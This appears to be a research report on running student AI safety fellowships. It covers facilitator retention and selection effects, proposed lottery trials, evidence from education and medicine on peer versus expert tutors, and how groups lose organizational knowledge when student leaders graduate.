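The course had 16 facilitators in winter and nine in summer. Its report doesn't give the number who led groups in both rounds, but at most 56% of the winter facilitators returned. If none did, the course would have needed nine of its 30 winter graduates, or 30%, to staff the summer round from its own alumni.

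Campus groups could easily fill this gap. Each term, a group could record how many fellows started and finished, how many it asked to facilitate, how many agreed, and which facilitators came back. It should also record why the others left, so that those who graduated and couldn't return aren't counted with those who lost interest.

### Do facilitators stay because they facilitate?

Suppose a group finds that 60% of its facilitators are still active a year later, compared with 15% of its other alumni. The alumni who volunteered to facilitate were probably keener to begin with, had more free time and expected to be on campus. Because of this selection problem, we can't conclude from the comparison alone that facilitating keeps people involved.

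Almost everyone in Georgia Tech's group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in AI safety long-term, expressed interest in the subject early on. This gives some reason to suspect a selection effect, since many of these people might have stayed whatever the group offered them.

This matters for staffing because extra recruits may be less likely to return. For example, a group might have four keen facilitators, three of whom return each term. If it also persuades four reluctant alumni to lead cohorts, and only one of them returns, the return rate falls from 75% to 50%. A leader who planned on the 75% rate would expect six of the eight to return, but only four would.

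People who need more persuading don't always leave sooner. In *Answering the call*, Robinson, Meyer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 15,860 undergraduates at Grand Valley State University in Michigan to receive one of five recruitment emails for a paid tutoring programme. Of the students who got the ordinary email, 0.9% applied. An email that stressed the pay, which was the same for everyone, raised the application rate by 1.7 percentage points, nearly tripling it. It also raised the share of students working as tutors six months later by 0.6 percentage points.

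Based on these results, about half of the tutors hired through the pay email were still working after six months, compared with roughly two in five of those hired through the ordinary email. The second figure represents fewer than 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra recruits left faster.

Emails about helping children, building a career or meeting other students didn't increase applications. Yet half of the applicants said they mainly wanted to work with children, and only 2% said their main reason was pay. A group that asks its facilitators why they volunteered may therefore learn little about how to attract more. A group that offers a stipend should say so prominently in its invitation. An unpaid group could try different invitations and compare how many replies each gets.

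Surveys of fellows have a selection problem too. In UBC's survey of career intentions, the average rose from 3.41 out of 5 among the 22 people who answered after the first session to 3.69 among the 16 who answered after the last. If those 16 had all answered the first survey and nobody changed their mind, an average of about 2.7 among the other six would explain the whole increase. The survey was anonymous, so Lucy and Josh couldn't match each person's first and last answers.

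The German course reports that around a quarter of its participants planned a career in the field. In summer 2024, only about eight of the 60 active participants filled in the survey, so a quarter of respondents would be about two people.

### Tutors who went on to teach

No AI safety group seems to have tested whether facilitating keeps people involved, but education researchers have studied a similar step. Teach For America, a US nonprofit, recruits college graduates to teach for two years in low-income schools. Its Ignite programme has college students tutor for five hours a week, about the time it takes to lead a cohort on some AI safety courses.

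More than 500 Ignite tutors have so far joined the main teaching programme, according to Education Week (2026). This number alone isn't evidence that tutoring persuaded anyone to teach, since students who want to teach are more likely to become tutors. Dividing it by this year's 5,500 tutors wouldn't give a conversion rate either, because the 500 joined over several years and many current tutors haven't graduated yet.

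*Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) provides a better comparison. It covers roughly 6,000 people who applied to tutor between 2021 and 2024, and compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be about equally keen, so a difference in what they do later is probably due to tutoring. Tutoring raised the share who applied to the teaching programme from 6.7% to nearly 19%.

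The effect of tutoring was about 14 percentage points for students outside education degrees, though this estimate is less certain than the overall one. Tutoring made little difference to education students, most of whom had already decided to teach. If facilitating works the same way, a group might gain more by inviting a fellow who enjoyed the course but is undecided than one who already plans a career in AI safety. The fellow with a plan may be a better facilitator, but would probably have stayed involved anyway.

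The study measured applications, so it doesn't show how many tutors became teachers or how long they taught. Jung and colleagues also couldn't rule out that applicants found other routes into teaching. In AI safety, a tutor applying to teach is more like a facilitator applying to become an organizer or join a research programme than one leading a second cohort. That move would be good for the field but could still leave the group short of facilitators.

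Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, used the same method to study Teach For America's main programme. They surveyed 2007 applicants about a year after the successful ones finished their two years of teaching. Serving made people 43.3 percentage points more likely to work in education.

The cutoff didn't fully decide who taught. Staff reviewed borderline applicants a second time, and about a fifth of those selected turned down the offer, so scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of serving by only about 36 percentage points. To estimate the effect of serving, Dobbie and Fryer therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in service. For example, if the share working in education rose by 15.6 percentage points at the cutoff, the effect of serving would be 15.6 ÷ 0.36, or 43.3 percentage points.

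Only 31.2% of the applicants answered the survey, although the response rate didn't change at the cutoff. Leading an eight-week discussion is likely to have a much smaller effect, because these people had spent two years in full-time teaching jobs. The study also can't separate the effect of the programme from the effect of becoming a teacher.

A Chinese secondary school provides an even cleaner comparison because it assigned classroom leadership positions at random, so the results can't be due to keener students choosing to lead. *Learning to Manage and Managing to Learn* found that serving as a leader raised students' test scores and made them more likely to take initiative. But the study doesn't address whether they wanted to keep leading.

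These studies make it plausible that facilitating keeps some alumni involved who would otherwise leave, but none gives a number that a campus group could use in its replacement rule.

### Testing it by lottery

A group could test whether facilitating keeps people involved in any term when more alumni volunteer than it has cohorts. It would first check that every volunteer could do the job, so that no cohort got a poor facilitator by chance, and then assign the places by lottery. A year later it would compare everyone who won a place, including those who quit halfway, with everyone who didn't. It should count people who facilitated again separately from those who left for work in AI safety, since leaving for that work is a success but still creates a vacancy.

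One group is too small to learn much this way. Suppose 40% of the volunteers who get a place are still active after a year, compared with 20% of those who don't. The test would need about 80 people in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A group with eight volunteers for four places would need 20 terms to reach that number, but 20 such groups could do it in one. Kairos already supports organizers at dozens of universities, so it would be well placed to coordinate this.

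People who miss out on a facilitator place would need something else to do. If they leave because they are disappointed, the comparison will overstate how well facilitating keeps people in the group. The group could offer them a place the following year, which would still leave a full year for the comparison.

Most groups don't have spare volunteers, but they could choose at random whom to invite. Suppose 60 suitable fellows finish across several groups. Leaders personally ask a random 30 to facilitate, and still accept anyone else who volunteers. Twelve of the invited fellows and three of the others lead a cohort, a gap of 30 percentage points. A year later, ten of the invited fellows and seven of the others are active, a gap of 10 points. Dividing 10 by 30, as in the Teach For America study, suggests that facilitating kept about a third of the people whom the invitation persuaded to try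 it. With only 60 fellows, a gap this small could easily be chance, so a real test would again need many more.

The invitation itself might also keep people involved, since being asked can raise a person's ambitions. To reduce this problem, leaders could have an equally encouraging conversation with all 60 fellows but bring up facilitating with only half of them.

Fellowship places are easier to assign by lottery because more people want them. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech had 150 applicants for about 58 technical places. The organizers say their selection is noisy and that they missed several great applicants, so a lottery among the middling applications might not make selection much worse. They could admit the 30 strongest applicants, turn down the 40 weakest and draw lots among the other 80 for the remaining 28 places. A group that used a lottery could still keep its entry requirements.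 For example, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* at Harvard expects familiarity with basic machine learning.

This lottery would test whether the fellowship itself makes students more engaged, which Georgia Tech's 90% figure can't show. With 28 winners and 52 losers, though, the group would probably detect only a gap of more than about 20 percentage points. To detect a smaller one, it would have to combine results from several autumns, since it has few surplus applicants in spring. It would also need to track losers who got in the next term or took a similar course online, because they would make the fellowship look less effective than it was.

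## Whether a facilitator's experience changes what participants gain

Groups that train alumni to facilitate and groups that insist on researchers disagree about how much fellows lose when their facilitator has never done research. No AI safety group seems to have compared the two kinds of facilitator directly. The closest evidence comes from two large programmes with very different facilitators, and from universities that have compared student teachers with staff.

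### Summer 2021 and autumn 2022

EA Cambridge roughly rated the machine-learning background of the 28 facilitators in its summer 2021 round. It rated 11 at the level of a computer science undergraduate, 13 as having machine-learning skills but no doctorate, three at doctoral level and one at professional level. About 71% of the 168 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. At Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, where nearly all the facilitators had done AI safety research, about 60 of the 130 fellows (46%) were still attending when the organizers wrote up the semester.

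Taken alone, these figures suggest that researchers drive people away. But the two programmes differed in almost everything else too.

| | EA Cambridge, summer 2021 | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Online, across many time zones | On campus, during the semester |
| Length | Seven 90-minute discussions | Ten two-hour meetings |
| Cohort size | About 5 | About 10 |
| Reading | About two hours a week at home | All done in the meeting |
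| Admission | About two-thirds of applicants | Just over half of applicants |
| What the organizers counted | People who came to at least three-quarters of the discussions | People still coming near the end |

The last row alone rules out a direct comparison. Someone who attended the first six discussions of the 2021 course but skipped the seventh counts towards the 71%. A Harvard fellow who attended for most of the semester and then stopped doesn't count towards the 60, while one who attended every other week might.

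Programme length matters too. If the Harvard and MIT fellows left at a steady rate over ten weeks, about 58% would still have been there after seven, which would roughly halve the gap. MIT also lost many more people than Harvard. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment suggest this was because MIT's programme started later, had no office and attracted fewer groups of friends. A commenter on their post wondered whether cohorts of ten were too big.

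The same organizers ran two AI governance fellowships that term, also with experienced facilitators, and kept 14 of 15 participants. The commenter suspected that these participants were already interested in governance. At Georgia Tech, policy cohorts also kept far more of their fellows than technical ones did. On both campuses, the difference between courses was larger than the gap between 2021 and 2022, so the subject and the people it attracts could easily hide any effect of the facilitator.

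The 2021 facilitators were not beginners in AI safety either. EA Cambridge categorized them by machine-learning skill, but all of them had already read about AI safety. The 15 who answered a survey had read an average of 68% of the core texts before the course began. A campus alum who did all the reading has covered more of the syllabus, though often only once and very recently.

Comparing the stronger and weaker facilitators within the 2021 round wouldn't answer the question either. EA Cambridge matched facilitators with participants by experience, so any difference between cohorts could have come from the participants.

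### Popular facilitators and effective ones

Fellows care about expertise as well as friendliness, as Yixiong and Parv heard from theirs at Georgia Tech. Medical students in Brazil felt even more strongly about expertise in a problem-based learning course, where small groups work through a case with a tutor. In *Brazilian medical students’ perceptions of expert versus non-expert facilitators*, 95% of 252 students agreed that tutors with subject expertise were very good at building knowledge, while only 6% agreed for non-experts.

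However, students can learn as much from a tutor they like less. Gerhardt-Szep, Kunkel and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating differently tutored groups in problem-based learning in a German dental curriculum*, randomly assigned students to tutors who either actively facilitated the group or mostly held back. Students found the active tutors more motivating and more effective. Groups whose tutors held back gained slightly more knowledge, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.08).

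The only evidence from the 2021 course is participants' own ratings. On average, the 83 participants who filled in the final survey rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10 and put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68%, up from the 57.5% they remembered from before the course. About half of the participants didn't respond, and EA Cambridge didn't break the results down by facilitator.

Ratings still matter in a voluntary course, because fellows who rate their facilitator poorly may leave, even if they would have learned as much from that facilitator as from a higher-rated one.

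### Students and professors at a Dutch business school

The best evidence on learning comes from a business school in the Netherlands, where a student's tutor could be anyone from a fellow student to a full professor. In *Are Professors Worth It?*, Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz (2018) used the records of 12,257 students over six academic years. Apart from timetable clashes, the school assigned students at random to tutorial groups of up to 16, so the professors didn't end up with the best students. All groups on a course used the same readings, exercises and plan, and tutors guided the session and helped when students got stuck.

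Feld and colleagues estimated how much each instructor added to students' grades. They predicted each grade from facts such as the student's earlier grades and age, then measured how far an instructor's students tended to beat the predictions. To reduce the influence of luck, they judged an instructor in each term by the results from that instructor's other terms.

Instructors differed very little in their effect on grades. One who was a standard deviation better than average raised grades by 0.038 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of a standard deviation in grades. Rank mattered even less. Postdocs, who did best, raised grades by less than 1% of a standard deviation more than student instructors did. Full professors got slightly better course evaluations than student instructors, but their groups didn't get better grades. Rank was also unrelated to course dropout and, as far as a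 later survey could show, to graduates' earnings.

In *Students are Almost as Effective as Professors in University Teaching* (2019), the same economists looked for cases where student instructors do worse, using a different method and a somewhat different sample. They found small losses from student instructors in non-mathematical courses, in courses after the first year and among weaker students. The losses also seemed to build up for people who had had seven or more student instructors, though only 3% of the sample had had that many. The economists concluded that the school could safely use somewhat more student instructors, but that using only student instructors would probably do some harm.

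These student instructors have a lot in common with campus alumni. The school picked them mainly for their grades, their experience of the course and their English, and they taught only 2.4 courses on average in the six years, compared with 7.9 for senior staff. The business school's students were less like fellows. They had lectures as well, so their tutor wasn't their only source of expertise, and they had an exam to prepare for. Attendance was also compulsory, so the study can't show whether a weak instructor would have led students to stop coming.

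### Trials in medical schools

Medical schools often use near-peer teaching, in which students teach others who are a little behind them. Khapre, Deol and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Peer Tutor*, combined 16 studies, most of them randomized, that compared near-peers with faculty or other experts. In the six studies that measured knowledge, the average difference was 0.08 standard deviations, or less than one mark on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of ten marks. The confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.34, so either group could still have a modest advantage. Results also varied a lot between studies. The studies of practical skills didn't show a clear difference either.

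A larger review, *Effectiveness of peer teaching in health professions education*, covered 44 randomized trials and found that peer teaching was about as good as conventional teaching for theory and better for practical procedures.

Most of the studies that Khapre and colleagues combined covered skills with an accepted technique, such as examining a newborn or scanning a heart. Near-peers may do less well at teaching the theory behind a technique. *Peer teachers as ultrasound instructors?* describes six comparisons between peers and faculty. Peers did equally well in five and better in one. But in one study, experts were better at teaching the basic principles and physics. The peers in that study had gone straight to hands-on scanning without a theoretical introduction.

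Many near-peers are also further ahead of their students than a campus alum would be. In one of the studies, sixth-year students taught second-years.

*The Impact of Tutor Expertise on the Students’ Scores in Active Learning Methods* (Mlika, Zorgati and Mezni, 2022) pooled trials with 3,169 students and found higher scores for those with non-expert tutors. The average result is close to meaningless because "expert" meant a subject specialist in some of the trials, a tutor with more empathy in others and a lenient tutor in another.

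In one trial, 118 medical students learned from either a psychiatrist who had researched and taught the topic or a psychologist who had done neither. The psychiatrist's students scored higher on the final test, but there was only one tutor of each kind, so the tutors' personalities could explain the difference. In a trial with dental students, the tutor's expertise made no difference.

### Questions without an agreed answer

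AI safety cohorts often discuss research that specialists still argue about. The nearest medical equivalent is probably critical appraisal, in which students learn to judge whether a published study supports its conclusions. Widyahening, Findyartini and colleagues randomly assigned 241 students in Indonesia to staff tutors or near-peers (*Evaluation of the role of near-peer teaching in critical appraisal skills learning*, 2019). Khapre and colleagues report that students were about equally satisfied with both. But the near-peers were newly graduated doctors, with years more training than most campus alumni. Critical appraisal also has established rules, such as checking whether a trial assigned its patients at random, while no such checklist exists for deciding whether a company's evidence shows that its model is safe.

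Interviews at the University of Bern suggest how alumni might handle these discussions. Hari, Oppliger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Practical Skills Teaching by Near-Peers and Faculty*, held eight focus groups with 26 medical students and 22 near-peer teachers. Students found it easier to ask near-peers questions, and thought near-peers better understood what beginners find difficult. But near-peers tended to answer too quickly. One student said near-peers would explain the answer if nobody had responded within three seconds. Faculty were more willing to let students work on a question themselves.

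In medicine, a quick answer from a near-peer is usually at least correct, but in an AI safety cohort, an alum may present an open question as settled, for example by saying that interpretability will or won't catch a deceptive model. Training can teach facilitators to wait and to ask what evidence would change people's minds. It can't teach them in a weekend which disagreements are unresolved in the field and which come from misreading a paper.

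According to *Developing an integrated framework of problem-based learning and coaching psychology*, tutors who know the subject tend to direct the discussion more, and may need to learn when to use their expertise. This applies to researchers too. A doctoral student can stop a discussion by spending 20 minutes defending their own research agenda, just as an alum can by answering too soon.

The Bern interviews covered practical skills rather than group discussion, and half of the students had been near-peer teachers themselves. But the interviews, the ultrasound study and the Dutch results for later-year courses together give some reason to expect the gap to widen as the material gets harder. That supports having alumni lead the early weeks of a course and reserving researchers for the technical ones.

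### Printed readings and session guides

Groups can also make the programme depend less on the facilitator, for example by having everyone read during the meeting. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment found that this greatly improved comprehension and discussion, perhaps because nobody was rushing to finish beforehand and the text was fresh in people's minds. The longer meetings didn't seem to tire people. At a workshop in 2024, AI safety group organizers voted nine to two in favour of reading in the session. Many also prefer paper, because people can write on it and aren't tempted by other tabs.

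None of them tested whether this helps weak facilitators more than strong ones, but there are good reasons to think it would. When half the cohort hasn't done the reading, the facilitator has to summarize it, and any misunderstanding spreads to everyone who relied on the summary. A group at the University of Buenos Aires splits each session in two, so that those who have prepared discuss open questions and the rest get a short summary. If everyone has just read the same printed page, no summary is needed, and a fellow who thinks the facilitator is wrong can point to the relevant paragraph.

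Participants spend less time on a course overall when they do the reading in the session. Harvard and MIT's course took 20 hours, while participants in the 2021 course who answered the survey spent an average of 4.8 hours a week, or about 34 hours over seven weeks. A printed reading also can't help with a question about something published last month.

A written guide is the other common safeguard, and the best evidence for it comes from schools. Jackson and Makarin (2018), in *Can Online Off-The-Shelf Lessons Improve Student Outcomes?*, ran an experiment that gave mathematics teachers ready-made lessons. It involved 363 teachers and more than 27,000 pupils in Virginia, according to J-PAL's *Providing High-Quality Online Lesson Plans to Improve Student Learning*. Pupils whose teachers got the lessons and support in using them improved by 0.09 standard deviations. The benefit was much larger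 for weaker teachers, who seem to have used the lessons in place of their own planning. Better lessons and more time for other tasks both appear to have helped.

The Dutch results fit this pattern. The instructors didn't choose the materials or write their own session plans, and differences between them were smaller (2% of a standard deviation) than differences between university lecturers in other studies (5% to 12%). A shared plan may be part of the reason, though tutors and lecturers also do different jobs.

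Session plans for an AI safety course would probably help alumni facilitators more than researchers too, but only if the facilitators use them. Some cohorts in the 2021 round failed despite the guide, partly because rescheduling across time zones was so hard. Participants also skipped many of the written exercises because their facilitators never brought them up. A group could avoid this by setting aside ten minutes of each session for one exercise.

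### A fair comparison

To find out how much a facilitator's research experience matters, several groups would have to run the same course with both alumni and researchers as facilitators. They would use the same syllabus, cohort size and meeting length, and give all facilitators the same training and session plans. They would then use a lottery to assign the fellows available on a given evening to an alum or a researcher. This would compare facilitators in much the same way that Harvard and MIT's organizers compared readings.

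Comparing the 2021 and 2022 programmes would require at least a single definition of attendance. The simplest is the average share of meetings attended, counting everyone who enrolled, including those who came only once.

The groups would also have to test what fellows understood. After the 2021 round, EA Cambridge considered adding a survey of this kind. A good test might ask fellows to explain the difference between inner and outer alignment in their own words and give the best objection to an argument they find convincing. Fellows would take it before and after the course, and the markers wouldn't know who had taught each fellow. The second question matters because a confident but careless facilitator could produce fellows who know the terms but can't question the arguments.

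One campus couldn't do this alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in test scores, the groups would need about 37 cohorts of each kind, or nearly 600 fellows. This assumes that eight fellows in each cohort take the test and that a tenth of the variation in scores is between cohorts. Georgia Tech, which ran 16 cohorts in 2024–25, would need more than four years at that rate, but a dozen groups with six cohorts each could almost do it in one. A study this size would miss a difference as small as the one between Dutch students and professors, but a difference that small shouldn't affect whom a group recruits.

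A study that swapped facilitators halfway would need fewer cohorts. Widyahening and colleagues used a crossover design, in which each group of students has both kinds of tutor. One AI safety cohort could have an alum for four weeks and then a researcher for four, while another had them in the opposite order, with a test after each half. But fellows would have to get used to a new facilitator, and if one dropped out after the swap, it would be hard to tell which facilitator was the cause.

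A test at the end of the course would still miss some of what researchers may offer. *Does your group matter?*, a review of research on problem-based learning groups, found 38 studies that measured students' experiences or perceptions, 24 that measured knowledge and six that measured behaviour. None followed students into work. AI safety groups could wait a year, then ask everyone who enrolled whether they are working or doing research in the field. They should also ask whether the facilitator introduced them to anyone who helped them enter it, since a researcher with many contacts could help a few fellows a great deal without raising the average test score.

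## What knowledge survives when student leaders leave

A group can find enough good facilitators and still run a worse fellowship after a handover, because the new team doesn't know what the old team learned. How much the group forgets depends on whether the knowledge was held by people who are still around, written in documents that somebody reads, or kept by an outside organization. Nobody seems to have measured this in AI safety groups, but researchers have studied it in shipyards, shops, ambulance companies and a few student clubs.

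### A summer break in numbers

Economists call this loss organizational forgetting, and their standard model is one equation:

**Experience now = (share retained × experience last period) + new experience**

Experience here is a count of past work, such as ships built or cohorts run. If a group retains 100% of its experience from one period to the next, a cohort it ran five years ago helps it as much as last term's. At any lower rate, each cohort counts for less as time passes.

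Most student groups stop over the summer, so they lose old experience and gain none. Suppose the year has three four-month periods and a new group gains 10 units of experience in each teaching term.

| Retained over four months | End of autumn | End of spring | End of summer | End of second autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 10 | 18 | 14.4 | 21.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 16 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
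| 40% | 10 | 14 | 5.6 | 12.2 |

At 60% retention, the group ends its second autumn about where it was in its first spring, and it would never have more than about 20 units, or two terms' worth of experience. At 80% retention, the maximum is about 37 units. A small online summer fellowship that adds 5 units would raise the 60% group's total at the end of its second autumn from 15.8 units to 18.8.

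### From shipyards to ambulances

Estimates of how much knowledge is retained vary widely, even within one industry. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a summary of research on shipyards. According to the summary, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, which would leave 32% to 52% after four months. It gives Peter Thompson's later estimate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 78% to 89%. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson used records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, and thought the true rate might be zero.

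Other economists also suspect that the early estimates were too high. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who argue that simpler explanations account for the drops in productivity. A student group should be equally careful about blaming forgetting if attendance falls after a handover, since weaker publicity or a worse timetable could also explain it.

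Forgetting also appears in service work. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of making each pizza fell as a store gained experience, but what the store had learned depreciated over time. This knowledge spread only between stores with the same owner. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* finds that forgetting also affected the gains from 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car maker.

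These studies mostly can't distinguish skill loss among people who stayed from knowledge lost when others left. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these effects by tracking individual paramedics in Mississippi. They used about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005 to calculate each paramedic's experience, and measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital. Companies carried over about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, so about 25% remained after a year.

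From one quarter to the next, a company kept about 77% of the past experience of its current paramedics, but only 37% of the experience of those who had left. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to individuals losing their skills.

The group at George Washington University had about six organizers in spring 2026 and lost three of them. If all six had equal experience and the ambulance rates applied, the group would keep 57% of its experience after three months, compared with 77% if nobody had left. If each person who left had three times the experience of each person who stayed, the group would keep 47%.

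A group that loses half its experience loses less than half its effectiveness, though. In the ambulance data, 50% more experience shortened trips to hospital, which averaged 36 minutes, by only about 40 seconds. Organizers probably learn much more from their first few cohorts than from their twentieth, so a group that keeps a few experienced people may keep most of the benefit of experience.

### When a whole class leaves at once

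Students tend to graduate together, whereas paramedics can leave in any month. Teaching hospitals have the same problem each July, when many experienced trainee doctors leave and a similar number of new ones arrive. Robert Huckman and Jason Barro call this "cohort turnover" and studied it using five years of admissions data from a large sample of American hospitals.

*New Hospital Residents and Increased Mortality* (2005), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients at the average major teaching hospital stayed about 2% longer after new residents arrived in July. Deaths, adjusted for patients' risk, rose by about 4% in July and August. Both remained above normal for about six months, which is longer than a university term. A student group that took as long to recover would run its whole busy autumn round below its usual standard.

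The hospitals that relied most on trainees seemed to avoid the rise in deaths, and the economists had preliminary evidence that closer supervision helped. That supports keeping a former leader as an adviser during the first term, even for an hour a week. But the July effect is disputed. In *The July Effect That Wasn't*, nickmark argues that the idea spread through hospitals for about fifteen years because it felt true, even though an earlier study had found no effect.

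### Whether set procedures soften the loss

Written procedures should help if new people follow them. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, tested this with 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but higher turnover did no measurable harm at stores where managers enforced standard procedures.

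*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a newer test, used data from 30 divisions of one agency. For tasks with fixed rules, performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then worsened once turnover became high. Student groups lose a third or more of their organizers in an ordinary year, so procedures may protect them less well than they protected the shops.

The retail managers also used discipline to get employees to follow the rules. Student leaders lack that power, and a volunteer who thinks a checklist is pointless can ignore it or quit. Oxford's former leader felt awkward even asking volunteers to put up posters. And Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks, which describes booking a room much better than leading a discussion about whether a company's safety evidence is convincing.

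For less routine work, how the team communicates may matter more. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, gave 109 four-person groups (average age 22) problems that required creativity. In some groups everyone could talk to everyone, while in the others all communication went through one person. The experimenters replaced a member in some of the groups.

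The groups where everyone could talk to everyone else did better when their membership stayed the same. They had learned who knew what, which psychologists call transactive memory, but a newcomer couldn't easily see how they had divided the work. The groups with a central person did better when someone new joined. Argote and colleagues think the simple structure made it obvious to newcomers whom to ask, and that the extra one-to-one contact helped the group use the newcomers' ideas.

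A student group could copy this by making one person the contact for all new facilitators during their first term. But if that person graduates without a deputy, the group loses the only member who knew what the others were doing. The contact should therefore include a successor in conversations with new facilitators before leaving.

Small groups also lose a larger share of their experience when one person leaves. The average ambulance company had handled about 459 injury calls in the previous three months, and the average paramedic about 18, so one departure removed roughly 4% of the company's recent experience. One departure from a team of 12 removes about 8% on average. If only one person has ever run the governance course, their departure may remove everything the group knew about running it.

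### What student clubs keep and lose

A student group at the University of Alberta organized a conference each year. Its members were on a two-year graduate programme and served one year as a junior and the next as a senior, which seemed a good way to pass on knowledge. But only three of the eight junior posts were filled, so many of the next year's seniors would start untrained.

Luther and Landry, in *An Exploratory Study of the Knowledge Needs of Student Groups*, interviewed eight of the 11 members of a student group. The group's shared drive held files from three earlier years, but they were badly organized and few current members knew what was in them. The group also had a drawer of papers that people rarely opened. Luther and Landry recommended a report from each departing senior, templates for emails and posters, and an orientation manual. Since few members knew what the old files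 contained, the group would probably also need to show each new member where to find the new documents.

Engineering teams lose even more people. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) surveyed student teams that build rovers for a European competition. About 14% of the teams had kept fewer than one in ten of their 2024 members, while 36% had kept more than half. Every team rated passing on knowledge as at least moderately difficult. The percentages could come from as few as 14 teams, so they are weak evidence about student teams in general.

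The rover teams tried workshops for newcomers, pairs of junior and senior members, and shared repositories. But they often failed to record why earlier members had chosen a design, so newcomers had to work out the reasons from the finished rover. A facilitation lead who inherits only a reading list has the same problem. Ellis (2003) complains in *The Need for Institutional Memory* that new officers in volunteer associations often change things without asking how they came to be that way.

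The racing team Revolve NTNU in Norway manages with few returning members. Gina Sofie Fasseland, one of its leaders, estimated in Stratmann's *Interview with Gina, Revolve NTNU* that only 10% to 15% of members stay for another year. The team's main advantage is that many former members are still at the university. At the start of each year, new members present their plans to these former members, who criticize them before building starts.

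A fellowship could use the same approach. In early September, the new facilitation lead could spend an hour presenting the syllabus, timetable and cohort sizes to former facilitators who are still on campus. Those too busy to lead a cohort may still have an hour to point out problems, such as a third week that always runs over.

Revolve also keeps written standards for its software and builds it from parts with fixed inputs and outputs, so a newcomer can replace one part and keep the rest. A syllabus can work the same way if each week has a stated purpose and doesn't depend on a particular reading from the week before. A new facilitator could then replace the week on policy without rewriting the course.

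People are more willing to write things down if they can see someone using the result. *Project-based Learning within a Large-Scale Interdisciplinary Research Effort* (2014) reports that most students on a long research project embraced documentation once they saw their peers and mentors use it. A departing facilitator is likely to write better notes if her successor opens them during a planning meeting and asks about what is missing. *Academic League of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a student AI club that turns its finished projects into tutorials, recorded talks and courses, so members write for an audience as well as for a successor. The paper gives no measure of how much this helps.

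### What a facilitator can write down

People are especially prone to forget tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, according to earlier research that David and Brachet cite. Facilitation leads have several such tasks, some of which they do only once or twice a year. A lead who opened applications last September may not remember this September which form to copy or when to email the departments. These steps are also the easiest to write down, so the transition document should cover them first.

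Session plans and worked answers can also help with some of the teaching. They help much less with judging how long to let a silence continue, how to stop someone who talks too much, or whether a quiet fellow is bored or lost. A facilitator has to make these judgments in a few seconds, and most people learn how by watching someone else, trying it themselves and hearing afterwards what they missed.

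New facilitators can pick up this tacit knowledge by co-leading with an experienced one. A group that can't spare a second facilitator could record how a returning facilitator handled a difficult discussion and base a training role-play on it. The record preserves the situation, but new facilitators still have to practise responding to it.

Facts about AI become less useful even if nobody leaves. David and Brachet point out that turnover does less harm when technology is changing, because departing workers take knowledge that would soon have lost much of its value. If a graduating facilitator's best material is about what language models couldn't do in 2024, her successor may be better off without it.

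Fellows also arrive with new questions. Kairos reports that many recent applicants to its programmes say they became interested in AI safety because of events such as the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Notes from the previous year could not prepare a facilitator to discuss that release. Some material stays useful for longer, including the distinction between inner and outer alignment. A group could mark each page of its notes with the date it was last checked, and have facilitators recheck the notes for the weeks on current models and laws before every round.

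### Mentors and regional organizers

Outside organizations can preserve some knowledge when all of a group's student leaders leave. A group that loses its own syllabus can use BlueDot Impact's or the AI Safety Atlas, and a new leader can ask an organizer at another university for advice. The evidence from pizza stores suggests that separate owners don't automatically learn from each other, so someone has to arrange it.

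Kairos does much of this through Pathfinder, which now supports more than 100 organizers a semester. The mentoring began in the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kairos took it over in 2024 as the Fieldbuilder Support Program. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, handed Kairos its funding for student groups. Kairos combined the mentoring and funding, and offered each group $500 to start with and more once its leaders had drafted a budget with their mentor.

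Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* describes three weekly one-hour calls between a mentor and an organizer, followed by monthly or bimonthly calls. The mentor earns $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. With monthly calls, an organizer gets about six hours of advice in a semester. That is enough to discuss a plan for recruiting facilitators and review how it went, but far less than a successor gets from working beside the outgoing leader every week.

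A mentor from another campus also won't know which administrator approves room bookings or why last year's treasurer fell out with the student union. Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* describes a one-semester programme, so a mentor may not stay with a group through a change of leaders. The outgoing leader could make the mentor's advice more useful by bringing the successor to the last call of the spring and asking the mentor to take notes.

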